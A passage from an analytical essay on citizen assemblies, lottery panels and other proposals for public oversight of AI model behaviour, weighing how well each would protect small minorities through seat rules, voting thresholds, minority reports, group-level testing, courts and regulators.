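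Huang and colleagues decided not to analyse their results by demographic group because they were worried about privacy and about appearing to speak for particular groups on the basis of a small sample. They accept that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalised people are properly represented. Their caution is understandable, but without the analysis nobody can say whether the 75 principles suited Black or disabled participants as well as they suited everyone else. OpenAI reported agreement by section of the Model Spec, and Hitzig and colleagues suggest that others could use CoVal to report results for subgroups. For Meta's 2023 forum, researchers compared participants by gender, age, education and use of chatbots, none of which identifies an ethnic or religious minority. The published summaries of the industry forum compare two countries but not groups within them.

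Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) did report results by race and religion in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, a project that developed policies for AI assistants with the American public. Participants answered questions in large online dialogues, and the researchers used software to find answers that appealed to people on different sides. GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses, which experts and members of the public helped to revise before a final vote. Between 75 and 81 per cent of participants supported the finished policies, as did at least 70 per cent of every group the researchers compared, including racial and religious groups.

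Konya and colleagues therefore show directly that no broad racial or religious group rejected the result, which the larger companies' projects do not. The check has limits for smaller groups, because a category such as "other religion" can combine people with little in common. The policies also began as points of agreement, so one would expect high support across groups. A clause that only one minority wanted would probably have dropped out before the final vote, and the people who wanted it could still have voted for the rest.

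## Proposals for citizen oversight of AI behaviour, tested against the evidence

None of the panels described so far could make a company change its model. Several proposals published in 2026 try to give ordinary people more influence. Some are about model behaviour, such as what a chatbot refuses to write, while others are mainly about policy, meaning what companies may build, how fast, and under whose supervision.

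### What citizens would decide

The most detailed plan for model behaviour is the People's AI Constitution Council, which Frazier (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, set out in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A hundred randomly selected Americans would serve two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three behaviour documents, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. AI companies, research organisations, universities and anyone who collected 100,000 signatures could submit documents. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would analyse the submissions but not choose among them.

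Frazier wrote a second proposal with the political scientist Andrew Reddie, *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (2026). Under this proposal, panels chosen by lottery would work through invented cases of the kind a government model might face, such as a difficult court dispute. Officials would give models the same cases and favour the ones whose answers and reasons came closest to the panels'.

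In August, the political theorist Hélène Landemore made a much larger proposal in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She called for a worldwide consultation, run through the AI companies' own chatbots, that could produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then test the draft in online discussions with each other, and national assemblies and a final global assembly could amend or replace it.

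A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that labs and governments would mostly prefer to slow AI development together but don't trust one another to do it. They need a way to check on their rivals and a witness that every side finds credible. Evaluators engaged by the labs can't fully provide this, so Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity and independent of both labs and national governments.

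The Citizens' Track on AI governance would connect local discussions with international meetings. Its white paper came out on 6 July, as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The central idea is a "docking point", which Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes as a space where the people running a forum hear and consider evidence from public deliberations. In September, the campaign was still designing its toolkit for community assemblies, according to its website.

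| Proposal | Who takes part | Task | What would give it force | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier's council | 100 Americans chosen by lottery | Choose three behaviour documents | Access to federal contracts | Model behaviour |
| Frazier and Reddie's panels | Lottery panels matched to the people affected | Set a benchmark for government models | Preference when agencies buy models | Model behaviour |
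| Landemore's consultation | Users of AI platforms, then smaller groups and assemblies | Write a global constitution for AI | Reputation, and exclusion from joint research or chip supplies | Both |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | People from across the world | Help to pace frontier AI | Trust between rivals | Policy |
| Citizens' Track | Community assemblies linked to global forums | Inform AI governance | A commitment by forums to listen | Mostly policy |

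These proposals are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. According to Lawfare, Frazier and Landemore both belong to a Working Group on AI Constitutionalism, so their agreement that the public should help write AI constitutions doesn't count as two independent endorsements.

A global body also changes who counts as a minority. Muslims are about 1 per cent of Americans but about a quarter of the world's population. Black Americans are about half a per cent of the world's population, so a proportional assembly of 1,000 people would include five or six. Such an assembly would be an odd body to consult about a slur with a particular American history, though it might be a good one to consult about a worldwide slowdown.

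Landemore would report the consultation's results by region, so that a Western majority on privacy, say, doesn't hide a different view in Africa or India. That is better than one world average, but India's result wouldn't show what Muslims in India had said. She also cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models tend to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold. Using such models to summarise what humanity wants could therefore erase the least common answers. Landemore suggests that several models in dialogue would leave a better record of disagreements, though she accepts that a few labs would still control them.

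One objection is that the first draft would leave many people out. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. This is true, but American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, so a minority has good reason to want its protection in the first draft.

The Citizens' Track could give small groups a majority in an assembly, which a national lottery can't. If a disability organisation held its own community assembly, for example, most of the participants could be disabled people. They would have presence and voice, but their influence would depend entirely on the officials at the docking point.

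### Which tasks suit an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies can work out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and can review afterwards whether an institution behaved legitimately. They shouldn't diagnose technical incidents, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would choose the response within limits that an assembly had set in advance.

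Xiyue argues for the division from the nature of the tasks and has not tested it, but it fits well with the French climate convention, whose members relied heavily on experts. The proposal for reviewing conduct also resembles Bagg's oversight juries, which would need less teaching than a panel that makes policy.

The line between values and diagnosis is less clear for minorities, because somebody has to decide what counts as an incident. On the platform described earlier, 500 of the 100,000 harmless posts contain a reclaimed slur. Suppose an update raises the number of those 500 that the model wrongly removes from 100 to 400, while wrongful removals of other posts stay at 600. The overall error rate rises from 0.7 to 1 per cent, so engineers who investigate only when it passes 2 per cent would not look. An assembly couldn't find the fault in the update, but it could have decided beforehand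 that a rise in the error rate from 20 to 80 per cent for any one kind of speech must trigger an investigation.

Limits on emergency action could matter even more. If attackers found a way around a model's safeguards that worked only in Somali, the quickest fix might be to refuse every request in Somali, and few people outside the Somali-speaking community would notice. An assembly that had planned for such cases might allow the block for three days, then require the company to restore the service or publicly justify the delay. Members would need to hear from speakers of minority languages to anticipate the problem.

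### Frazier's council under the four tests

If Frazier's council were a simple random draw, a group making up 2 per cent of the population would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.98^100) of having no member on it. Over five councils, or ten years, the chance that at least one would have no member from the group is 51 per cent. Each new council, even one without a member from the group, could amend or replace the documents its predecessor chose.

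Frazier wants the members to be a "representative group", which probably means quotas. Quotas could guarantee the 2 per cent group its two seats, but only if the organisers listed it and enough of its members volunteered. The two-year term is likely to make recruitment harder, since the most demanding processes have had the lowest response rates. More members would probably drop out, too. Frazier doesn't discuss pay, alternates or employers who won't hold a job open. The council would therefore probably include members of large minorities, but it couldn't be relied on to include members of small ones.

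Its main weakness on voice is the briefing. AI experts in government and industry would compile the training material, with CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) probably taking a central role. Some of the people teaching the members could therefore work for companies whose documents the members would be choosing between. CAISI isn't an obvious counterweight to those companies. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that it is part of the Commerce Department and that the government has renamed it twice.

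Frazier's proposal gives affected groups no part in the briefing. This is a serious omission, because the assemblies in Ireland and South Australia suggest that testimony can win votes for a minority. It would be easy to fix, since the council could spend a few of its many briefing days hearing witnesses nominated by minority organisations.

Members would also choose among finished documents instead of drafting them. Suppose the document with the best rules on medical advice, privacy and honesty also requires the model to flag every slur. A member who objected to that one rule could oppose it only by voting against the whole document, much as French members had to vote on measures in blocks. Later councils could amend the document, but by then the people it served badly would have lived with it for two years.

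A minority could enter its own document if it collected the required 100,000 signatures. The United States has about 270 million adults, so a condition that affects one in 10,000 of them affects about 27,000 people. If all of them signed, they would still need about 73,000 signatures from other people. They would also have to write or borrow a complete behaviour document, though only one paragraph of it might concern them.

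### Choosing three documents from 100 votes

A minority's influence would depend on the voting rule, which Frazier doesn't specify. Suppose 26 members want document M, which protects reclaimed language, while the other 74 prefer A, B and C. If each member may vote for three documents and the three with the most votes win, M loses with 26 votes, while A, B and C get 74 each.

A proportional rule would give a different result. Under the single transferable vote, for example, members rank the documents, and any document that reaches a fixed quota wins a place. With three places and 100 members, the quota is 26, because four documents can't each have 26 votes. The 26 supporters of M could secure one of the three places whatever the others did.

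This protects an opinion minority far better than a bare majority or an 80 per cent threshold would. But a 2 per cent group with two members would need 24 allies who ranked its document first. The rule also applies to any minority, so 26 members hostile to immigrants could secure a document too.

The gain could disappear at the next step, because a developer has to adopt only one of the three documents and may choose whichever is cheapest or closest to its existing text. If every developer picked A, M would be on the official list but would not affect any model. In that case, Frazier's plan would pass the test of influence, given a suitable voting rule, but fail the test of outcome.

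Contracts could close part of this gap by requiring a developer to offer a separate version of its model trained on each document. That would cost more, and officials would still choose which version to use, while a person whose benefit claim the model assessed would have no say. The effect would be even weaker outside government, since a social media platform doesn't need a federal contract to remove posts. Frazier expects private customers to prefer models that meet the council's standard, but they might just as easily all prefer A.

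CAISI would also evaluate how models trained on each document perform. This may be the most useful part of the plan for minorities, because a model can fail to provide the protection a written rule calls for, as happened when researchers gave ShieldGemma a rule on reclaimed language. But Frazier doesn't require CAISI to report results separately for different groups.

### Panels as a benchmark

Frazier and Reddie's plan does more to address who takes part, because organisers would match each panel to the population that a particular government model affects. For immigration cases, the panel would reflect the demographics of the communities that appear before immigration courts. A group with one or two seats on a national panel could then hold most of the seats on a matched panel.

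Panel members may share a demographic profile with people in court without facing deportation themselves. A citizen whose grandparents came from Guatemala, for example, could fill the seat meant to represent a Guatemalan asylum seeker. Organisers would have to decide whether non-citizens may serve, and whether people with open cases could speak freely in a process run by the government.

Scoring models by their average agreement with the panel can again hide errors that affect minorities. Suppose a committee writes 50 cases and two of them involve deaf people. A model that matches the panel on every case except those two scores 96 per cent. A model that gets those two right but misses three others scores 94 per cent, so officials would prefer the first model.

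Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the benchmark rewards similarity to the public, not good reasoning. A model that treated an unpopular minority more fairly than the panel did would lose marks for it. For polarised questions, they propose testing instead whether a model can represent the competing lines of reasoning fairly. That should help political camps, whose arguments are well known, but it would do little for a small community whose case nobody has written down.

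They also claim that nobody can pack a lottery, but the Irish recruiter who filled seven seats through friends and family came close. Their safeguards for the commission that would run the process are more convincing: a cap on members from one party, staggered six-year terms, and removal only for cause. These would make it harder for a new president to take control of the test cases, though both parties can still overlook the same small group.

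### When a high threshold helps

DemocracyNext wants assemblies on AI to look for "super majority common ground". The next table shows how an 80 per cent threshold would affect the slur case if 70 of 100 members supported a change.

| Current rule | Proposed change | Bare majority | 80 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly use stays up | Flag every use | Passes, so users lose harmless posts | Fails, so users keep their posts |
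| The model flags every use | Let friendly use stay up | Passes, so users keep their posts | Fails, so users go on losing posts |

Since minorities usually turn to a panel because they dislike the current rule, the second row is probably the more common one.

A high threshold favours the status quo on larger questions too. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A panel that voted in line with any of those polls would fall short of 80 per cent, and development would continue at the pace the companies had chosen. General principles can attract more support. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent would support independent safety standards even if they slowed development,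 but only 63 per cent in another poll wanted a pause. A high threshold therefore tends to pass principles that nearly everyone accepts and block specific measures that would burden some people.

When a company releases its first model that describes strangers to blind users, no earlier policy exists, so the company's default becomes the rule that 80 members must agree to change. Panels that use high thresholds should therefore meet before release, or treat a new default as a proposal that needs approval like any other.

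### Comparing the safeguards

Most of the evidence for additional safeguards comes from juries, small experiments and other kinds of panel, so it can only suggest what would happen on a body like Frazier's council.

| Safeguard | Most relevant evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved seats | Florida conviction rates became roughly equal when the jury pool had a Black member, but three American evaluations found that group make-up had little effect on opinions | Someone must choose the groups, and extra votes may settle a close question |
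| Separate meetings beforehand | Like-minded groups in Finland mostly didn't polarise, but nobody has followed such a group into a mixed discussion | Extra paid days, and a risk that others see a faction |
| Higher thresholds | Outnumbered women spoke more when five-person groups had to be unanimous | They also block new protection |
| Published minority reports | Opponents' arguments on assisted dying in France reached parliament, which still passed the law | Cheap, but readers may identify the dissenters |
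| Rights outside the vote | France's Constitutional Council attached three reservations to that law | Someone must choose, interpret and enforce the rights |
| Appeals by affected groups | Meta's Oversight Board has struggled with the number of cases | Staff and delay |
| Tests of the model by group | Community experts found failures in pictures that had passed general safety filters | The community's time, and a risk that developers train for the test |

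Minority reports are the easiest of these to add. For instance, any five members could write two pages in their own words, and the organisers would publish them beside the recommendation. Facilitators wouldn't edit them, so nobody could turn a specific complaint into "some concern about context". The report should be as concrete as possible, with predictions that someone can check after six months, such as "this rule will remove most friendly uses of the word", rather than general objections such as "this rule ignores our community".

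A dissenting report lets panel members publish their objections but gives them no power over the decision. It also doesn't help people who have no member on the panel, unless organisers let witnesses publish reports too. If the commissioning body had to answer each report in writing, it would at least find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned it.

Some protections could be outside the panel's control. Before the first meeting, the commissioner would list rights that no recommendation may reduce, such as equally accurate medical information for people of every religion. Unlike seats or thresholds, such a right protects a group whether or not it has members, allies or good speakers on the panel. OpenAI's hard rules already work similarly, since users and developers can't switch them off, but OpenAI can change them. If the company could also remove the listed rights, they would be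 closer to promises, so an outside body would have to hold the company to them.

Precise rights are easier to enforce, but their drawbacks are also easier to see. Suppose no group may lose more than 2 per cent of its harmless posts. In the platform example, the model could then remove at most 10 of the 500 friendly uses, instead of 400. If the model can't tell friendly from hostile use, the company could meet that limit only by leaving nearly all the abuse up too. The right would protect some Black users while exposing others to abuse. It would also give the company a strong reason to build a better filter, which may be the right's main benefit.

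Appeals can correct a mistake that everyone on the panel missed. Frazier writes that Meta's Oversight Board, an appointed body of lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures, lacked the capacity for the appeals it received, and that observers thought it often chose cases that were in the news. If a platform removed a million posts a month and one author in a hundred appealed, the appeal body would get 10,000 cases a month. Letting an organisation challenge a default on behalf of everyone affected would be more practical. People would still need to know that a model had removed their post and which rule it had applied, and companies often don't tell them.

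Testing by group has the best direct evidence, in that it reliably finds problems. A panel could have debated the general picture filters for months without learning how badly they served people with dwarfism.

Tests also avoid the worst problem of small numbers. A pollster needs answers from about 400 members of a group to estimate its opinion to within five percentage points. Estimating how often a model wrongly removes a certain kind of post to the same precision takes about 400 posts, which 20 people could write or collect. The result would hold only for posts like those in the test, and the members would have to agree on which ones were harmless. The people who judged reclaimed slurs often disagreed. Testers would therefore do better to report disputed posts separately than to settle them by majority vote, which would let most of the minority group outvote the rest.

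Developers will train their models to pass any test they can see. Frazier and Reddie's solution for their own benchmark is to keep the cases sealed until the testing period. A community could do the same with its test, but developers would know the cases after the first round. Writing new ones several times a year would tire a small volunteer organisation.

A company, regulator or court could adopt both the tests and the rights now, without randomly selecting citizens, so the case for a citizen panel has to rest on something they can't provide.

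### Documents written inside companies

For most defaults today, the alternative to a panel is a decision by company staff. Anthropic took advice from a handful of outside experts before publishing its January 2026 constitution. Landemore complains that it did not consult the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, makes the same complaint about the industry in general.

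A lottery would bring in a much wider range of people. Claude's constitution lists five human authors. If a company picked five adults at random, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none of them belonged to a given group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, compared with 13 per cent for a panel of 100. Real authors aren't picked at random, and most have passed through similar universities and employers, which a lottery with an education quota would correct. Panel members could also embarrass the company more freely than staff, who depend on it for their salaries and shares.

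The best argument for a panel is that it has to give reasons for its decisions. When staff accept losing some posts in order to reduce abuse, they may never record whose posts those are. A panel that hears from both sides and publishes its votes and dissents creates a record that a minority can use against the company. The experiment with a public constitution also shows that outsiders can notice things staff miss, as participants did with disability.

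But the companies can fairly reply that, in the same experiment, the American public's version left out Anthropic's principles about people from non-Western or poorer countries. Staff can protect a group that the public has forgotten or dislikes, and they can correct a bad default in a week without waiting for a council to convene. Facebook once tried direct user votes on some of its policies but ended them because of low turnout, according to Frazier.

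It is unclear whether staff will keep protecting unpopular groups when doing so costs money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the labs would fund to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the American financial industry's self-regulator. Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises that self-regulator, while the new authority would have no such overseer. A citizen panel would at least let people outside the industry ask what the testers had measured, and for whom.

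### Courts, regulators and minority organisations

A minority needs votes to win before a panel, but in court one person with a good claim can win even if almost everyone else objects, and the judgment binds the company. Courts can also order a company to hand over documents, so a claimant may obtain error rates that a panel could only request. Courts therefore offer a large advantage to a group too small to appear in any sample.

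But the claimant needs a law to rely on. Discrimination law may help someone rejected by an algorithm for a job or a flat, but few laws entitle anyone to keep a joke on a private platform. Cases also take years and are expensive. In the United States, dictating what a behaviour document contains would also face objections under the First Amendment, which protects speech, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*. Frazier's council avoids some of this difficulty because developers can refuse federal contracts, though the law also limits the conditions governments can attach to those contracts.

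Regulators can act without waiting for somebody to sue. A regulator with the right powers could require every large developer to publish its error rates by group each quarter, and fine those that refused. None of the panel proposals includes such a power. But a regulator's idea of fairness can change after an election. An American executive order already directs agencies to buy models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and McMullan and Frazier describe a wider federal effort to influence the values in models. Members of an unpopular minority might reasonably prefer a panel of 100 randomly selected citizens to an agency whose leaders had campaigned against them.

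Minority organisations have the most direct knowledge of their communities. The Federation of American Scientists describes how the US Food and Drug Administration recruits Patient Representatives through open applications, staff outreach and patients' organisations. After vetting, they become temporary government employees, advise the agency's review divisions and serve on its committees. A lottery would almost never select someone with a rare disease, while a patients' organisation could suggest a dozen candidates. An AI regulator could recruit deaf people in the same way to help assess speech models.

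The political scientist Henry Farrell gives a more general reason to rely on organisations. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, on his blog Programmable Mutter, he argues that real democracy consists of groups struggling over power and resources, and that the most one can hope for is to moderate that struggle and make its results fairer. The case histories fit this view well. In Ireland, disabled campaigners helped to defeat a weak constitutional text after the assembly had finished and its members had no further say. Unlike a panel member, who serves once and as an individual, an organisation can return to the same company every year, bring a lawsuit or call a boycott.

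Organisations are only a partial answer, because some minorities have none and others have several that disagree. Disabled people's groups in France took opposite sides on assisted dying. The Black users who want to keep a reclaimed word and those who want it removed could each form an association that sincerely claimed to speak for the community. A company could then listen to whichever association asked for less. A judge might find no law that settled the dispute, and a regulator could measure each rule's effect on both groups but not say which harm was worse.

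A panel has the most to offer here. Its members could hear both associations, see the error rates and decide the question in public, giving reasons that the losing side could challenge. They would not share most of the experience involved, which is a drawback, but they would have no stake in either association or the company. Somebody else would still have to make the company follow their decision.
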